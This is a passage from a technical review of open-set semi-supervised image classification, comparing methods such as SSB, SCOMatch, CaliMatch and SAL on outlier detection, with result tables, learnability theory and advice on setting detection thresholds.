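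Pseudo-labels made no measurable difference to accuracy, given standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.27 points. Even FixMatch's pseudo-labelling, which is far less selective, added only about 0.2 points in the same setting, and FixMatch was much worse at detection.

Pseudo-labels may still be useful when labels are scarcer than in this experiment, which had 400 per class. Wallin and colleagues did not test SeFOSS with only a few labels per class, where FixMatch gains most over training on labels alone. Pseudo-labels seem to matter more in their CIFAR-100 experiment with 25 labels per class, where relaxing the energy limit raised accuracy by up to about three points before it harmed detection.

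### Labelling outliers but separating the features: SSB

SSB, by Fan and colleagues, accepts every confident pseudo-label, including those on outliers. It protects detection by passing the shared features through separate small networks for the classifier and the detector. The detector uses one-vs-all classifiers, as in OpenMatch.

The results below, for CIFAR-10 animals with 25 labels per class, show how classification and detection interfere with each other. Without confident pseudo-labels, the classifier trains only on images the detector accepts.

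| Separate networks? | Confident pseudo-labels? | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.1 | 0.897 |
| No | Yes | 90.3 | 0.635 |
| Yes | No | 78.5 | 0.909 |
| Yes | Yes | 91.7 | 0.948 |

Pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 12 points but badly harmed detection when both tasks used the same features. A classifier that learns to label trucks as horses moves their features closer together, but detection depends on keeping them apart. Adding a single network shared by both tasks didn't help (AUROC 0.639), so the improvement from giving each task its own features came from the separation rather than the added size.

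About 42% of the images that received pseudo-labels in SSB were outliers. When Fan and colleagues removed these using the true labels, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.3%. Some outliers share useful features with the class they resemble. On CIFAR-100, for example, the outliers that the network most confidently labelled "sea" had the sea in the background. The same wrong labels that harm detection can therefore improve accuracy, which helps to explain why the two don't always improve together.

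SSB also trains its detector on confident negatives. For example, if the dog output for an unlabelled image is below 0.01, the code uses that image as an example of something that isn't a dog. Ruling out a class is much easier to get right than naming the correct one, and training on these negatives raised AUROC from 0.900 to 0.948.

### Training on likely outliers as an extra class: SCOMatch

SCOMatch, by Wang and colleagues, adds a class for outliers to the classifier. With six known animals, for example, the network has seven classes, so it can label a truck as an outlier rather than as one of the animals.

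The new outlier class starts with no labelled images, so at every step SCOMatch picks the image in the unlabelled batch whose highest known-class probability is lowest. It adds this image to a queue of likely outliers and removes the oldest one. The queue holds eight images per known class, or 48 for six classes, so a known-class image added by mistake leaves after 48 steps. Each labelled batch then includes an equal number of images from the queue, labelled "outlier".

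Once the network has this class, it can use it for pseudo-labels too. If it gives a truck's weak view a high enough outlier probability, it trains the strong view to have that label. The threshold for the outlier class changes during training:

τ_out = 0.95 × (number of confident outliers) / (number of confident known-class images)

With 6,000 confident outliers and 20,000 confident animals, this gives a threshold of 0.285. The threshold cannot fall below a preset minimum or rise above 0.95. A second loss trains only the known-class outputs, using images whose pseudo-label is not "outlier".

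Wang and colleagues compared several methods with 25 labels per class. IOMatch, from 2023, has an extra class and uses one-vs-all classifiers to decide which images belong in it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 6 known | CIFAR-100, 55 known | CIFAR-100, 80 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 91.9 / 0.374 | 69.9 / 0.545 | 63.6 / 0.414 |
| OpenMatch | 54.9 / 0.625 | 67.1 / 0.849 | 52.1 / 0.749 |
| IOMatch | 93.0 / 0.535 | 69.2 / 0.702 | 63.7 / 0.632 |
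| SSB | 91.7 / 0.994 | 70.6 / 0.894 | 64.2 / 0.903 |
| SCOMatch | 94.1 / 0.999 | 71.1 / 0.903 | 64.4 / 0.940 |

SCOMatch and SSB are far better than FixMatch at detection without losing accuracy. The IOMatch results show that an extra class isn't enough by itself for good detection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to IOMatch's reliance on detectors that learn only from the labelled images, which may represent their classes poorly.

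SCOMatch worked better with one output layer for both classification and outlier detection than with a separate layer for each. On CIFAR-10, one layer gave 94.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 90.5% and 0.614 for two. This does not necessarily contradict SSB's result, because the two layers tested in SCOMatch shared the same features, and SSB needed additional networks to separate the features used for each task. SCOMatch instead trains the classifier to place outliers apart from the known classes.

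The method adds an image to its queue at every step, even when the pool contains no outliers. In that case, it would fill the queue with difficult images from the known classes and label them as outliers. Wang and colleagues report good detection of unfamiliar digits when 10% of the pool is outliers, but give no result for a pool without outliers.

### Calibrating the classifier and the detector: CaliMatch

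OpenMatch and its successors rely on thresholds, which work poorly if the probabilities are too high. *CaliMatch* keeps most of OpenMatch's structure and calibrates both the classifier and the detector during training.

The method smooths labels according to the network's current accuracy. Suppose the network gives a labelled image of a dog a confidence of 0.97, but only 80% of validation predictions with similar confidence are right. The code then sets the image's training target to 0.80 for dog and divides the remaining 0.20 among the other classes. The detector gets similarly softened targets, and the classifier and detector each learn their own softmax temperature.

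An unlabelled image receives a pseudo-label only if it passes two tests:

Σₖ pₖqₖ > 0.5 and maxₖ pₖ > 0.95

Here pₖ is the calibrated class probability and qₖ is the calibrated one-vs-all output. If an image has a dog probability of 0.97 but a one-vs-all output of 0.4 for dogs, the sum is about 0.39, and the image fails despite the high dog probability.

The main results report detection as an F1 score rather than AUROC. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of rejected images that are outliers and R is the share of outliers that the detector rejects. If half the test images were outliers, a detector that rejected everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The table compares OpenMatch with CaliMatch when 60% of the pool is outliers.

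| Known classes from | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Detector's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.7 → 96.6 | 0.858 → 0.889 | 0.105 → 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 0.881 → 0.883 | 0.126 → 0.064 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.7 → 68.6 | 0.696 → 0.687 | 0.338 → 0.114 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 44.0 → 44.7 | 0.688 → 0.691 | 0.396 → 0.238 |

Calibration improved in every row and accuracy rose by one to three points, but F1 hardly changed except on SVHN. So better calibration can improve the choice of pseudo-labels without helping the detector separate outliers much better. Calibrating also requires a labelled validation set, which is hard to set aside when labels are scarce.

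The same experiments also tested SCOMatch, which a different group developed. On CIFAR-100 with 60% outliers, its accuracy was 63.8%, slightly below FixMatch's 64.7%, but on CIFAR-10 it was 86.8%, slightly above FixMatch's 85.5%. Its advantage in accuracy therefore depends on the experimental setup.

Other recent methods address more specific weaknesses. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) aims to detect outliers and limit their influence reliably even when labels are scarce. For images arranged in a tree of categories, Wallin and colleagues proposed SemiHOC in 2026, which uses pseudo-labels for whole branches of the tree and takes into account when each label first appeared. They report that it can match a fully supervised baseline with a small number of labels per class. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) points out that OpenMatch, SeFOSS, SCOMatch and CaliMatch all assume balanced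 classes and do poorly when the unlabelled pool is imbalanced, since a rare known class can easily look like a group of outliers.

### Outliers of a kind absent from the pool

Most of the AUROCs so far are for seen outliers. A method that learns to reject vehicles may still accept a house number, especially if, like SCOMatch, it trains on vehicles as a class. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between seen and unseen outliers is still very large for SSB.

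Saito and colleagues tested the OpenMatch networks trained on CIFAR-10 animals with 100 labels per class on four datasets that were not in the unlabelled pool. The average AUROC was 0.950, compared with 0.997 on vehicles, which were in the pool. A network trained with every animal label but no unlabelled vehicles averaged 0.916 on the same four datasets, so the pool helped detection more than thousands of extra labels did.

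This result does not hold for photographs of flowers, which were not in the ImageNet-30 pool. On these, OpenMatch had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.882 for the fully labelled network. The CIFAR-10 test is also easier than it sounds, because one of its unseen datasets is CIFAR-100, which includes buses and pickup trucks.

For SeFOSS, Wallin and colleagues changed the outliers between training and testing. They used 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

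| Known classes | Outliers in the pool | AUROC on unseen outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN 0.99, noise 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 0.90, noise 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | CIFAR-100 0.91, SVHN 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN 0.91, noise 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 0.76, noise 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | CIFAR-10 0.77, SVHN 0.92 |

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, SeFOSS detected CIFAR-100 images almost as well after training with house numbers or noise (AUROC 0.90 and 0.91) as after training with CIFAR-100 images themselves (0.92). Most of its improvement over the labels-only network's 0.74 therefore did not require seeing CIFAR-100 images in training. It probably came from the better features that self-supervision produces. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, unseen CIFAR-10 images were harder to detect, and the AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77 was a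 modest gain over the labels-only network's 0.71.

### What unlabelled images can do in theory

Outlier detection can be impossible from known-class images alone. Suppose 10% of known-class images belong to a type A, such as blurry brown animals. If no outlier looks like A, a detector should accept type A images. If every outlier looks like A and outliers are common, it should reject them. The labelled data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule is right.

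*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with PAC learning theory. In this theory, detection is learnable if an algorithm with enough data can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the best possible detector. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), gives a condition that every learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. Fang, Li and Liu also note that the assumptions behind these proofs don't hold for some practical problems.

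In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary. Several problems meet only the second definition. In practice, though, a user may not know how much data a particular case needs.

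In the example above, we can use an unlabelled pool to tell the two worlds apart. If half the pool is outliers, type A makes up 5% of the pool in the first world and 55% in the second. But this helps only if future outliers resemble those in the pool.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, turn the idea into a two-step method called SAL (Separate And Learn).

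**Separate.** SAL trains a classifier on the labelled images and computes the average gradient ḡ of its loss. For each unlabelled image, it computes the gradient g using the predicted class as the label. It then finds the direction v in which the differences g − ḡ are largest overall, and scores each image by

score = ((g − ḡ) · v)²

Suppose v points along (2, 1). An outlier with g − ḡ = (2, 1) scores 5, and a known-class image with g − ḡ = (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.03. SAL treats images that score above a threshold as candidate outliers, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the known-class images score below it.

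**Learn.** SAL trains a second classifier to distinguish the labelled images from the candidates, and its output becomes the detection score.

SAL should work best before pseudo-labelling has made the network confident about outliers, because its scores depend on gradients. In the last layer, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the chosen label. If the network gives a truck a 99.9% probability of being a horse, this difference is tiny and the truck gets a low score.

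Its guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- The known-class images in the pool come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.
- Some network in the chosen family classifies the known classes with very little loss.
- The loss changes smoothly with the weights, and the weights are bounded.
- For any network with a low loss on the known classes, the average gradient on the pool differs from that on known-class images by more than ζ.

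If the lowest possible known-class loss is zero, the main error term for missed outliers disappears when ζ ≥ 1.011√π, where π is the share of outliers in the pool. When outliers make up half the pool, ζ must be at least 0.71. Du and colleagues measured a ζ of 2.49 for CIFAR-100 with texture images.

The bounds have other terms that shrink only with more data, including one that scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled images. With a million weights and 25,000 labels, √(d/n) is about 6. Unless the constants are very small, the bounds then allow an error rate above 100%, so they guarantee nothing. The theory explains why the method can work, but the evidence that it works on real networks comes from experiments.

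In those experiments, SAL's filter missed 30% of the texture images when CIFAR-100 was the known dataset, and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the known-class images. The second step made up for most of these errors, and the final FPR95 was 5.7%. When CIFAR-10 was the known dataset and CIFAR-100 images made up 10% of the pool, AUROC was 0.956 and FPR95 was 24.5%. When the pool contained a broad collection of random images, AUROC on five unseen datasets was between 0.963 and 0.982.

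These results come from experiments with 25,000 labelled images, so they don't show that SAL works with a few labels per class. One of its tests on unseen outliers is also weak, because the training and test outliers both come from Tiny ImageNet, cropped in one set and resized in the other.

### Choosing a score, a threshold and test outliers

The energy score is a sensible default for a classifier without its own detector. Wallin and colleagues compared it with softmax confidence in 12 settings before training on energy directly, and it was at least as good in all of them. But the largest improvement was 0.02, far smaller than the differences between training methods.

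A method with its own detector needs that detector's score to identify outliers. In one test of SSB, Fan and colleagues retrained the detector's last layer on the classifier's features, and AUROC on seen outliers fell from 0.892 to 0.540. The classifier's energy score would probably also detect these outliers poorly.

A working system also needs a threshold, but the labelled training images are a poor basis for setting it. A network usually scores them as more familiar than new images of the same classes, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them would reject more than 5% of new known-class images.

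Held-out labelled images avoid this bias but give an imprecise threshold when there are few of them. With 40 held-out images, a user could reject anything that scores below the second-lowest of them. On average, this rejects 2/41, or 4.9%, of new known-class images, but for a particular set of 40 the rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 13%. With 400 held-out images and the 20th-lowest score, the range narrows to about 3% to 7%. A user with only 40 labels in total would have to hold out all of them to get even the wider range, leaving none for training.

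Fresh unlabelled images can provide an upper limit on the share of known-class images that a threshold rejects. If the threshold rejects a share r of the fresh images, and at most a share π of them are outliers, then it rejects at most r/(1 − π) of the known-class images, apart from sampling error. For example, if it rejects 5% of the images and at most half are outliers, it rejects at most 10% of the known-class images. This requires a believable limit on how common outliers are.

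OpenMatch uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, which removes the need to choose one, but its failure with 25 labels per class shows that the problem remains. An easy safeguard is to check what share of the unlabelled pool the detector accepts. If it accepts only 0.3% of a pool that should mostly belong to known classes, it is not working properly.

The test outliers should include the kinds most likely to occur in use, with separate results for those present in the pool and those absent from it. Near-OOD images matter most if the system will meet similar but unknown classes, such as new species. Noise or blank frames are worth including even if they seem too easy, because OpenMatch detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.92 but did worse than chance on noise. The method's settings should be chosen on different outliers from those in the final test, or the result will be too optimistic.
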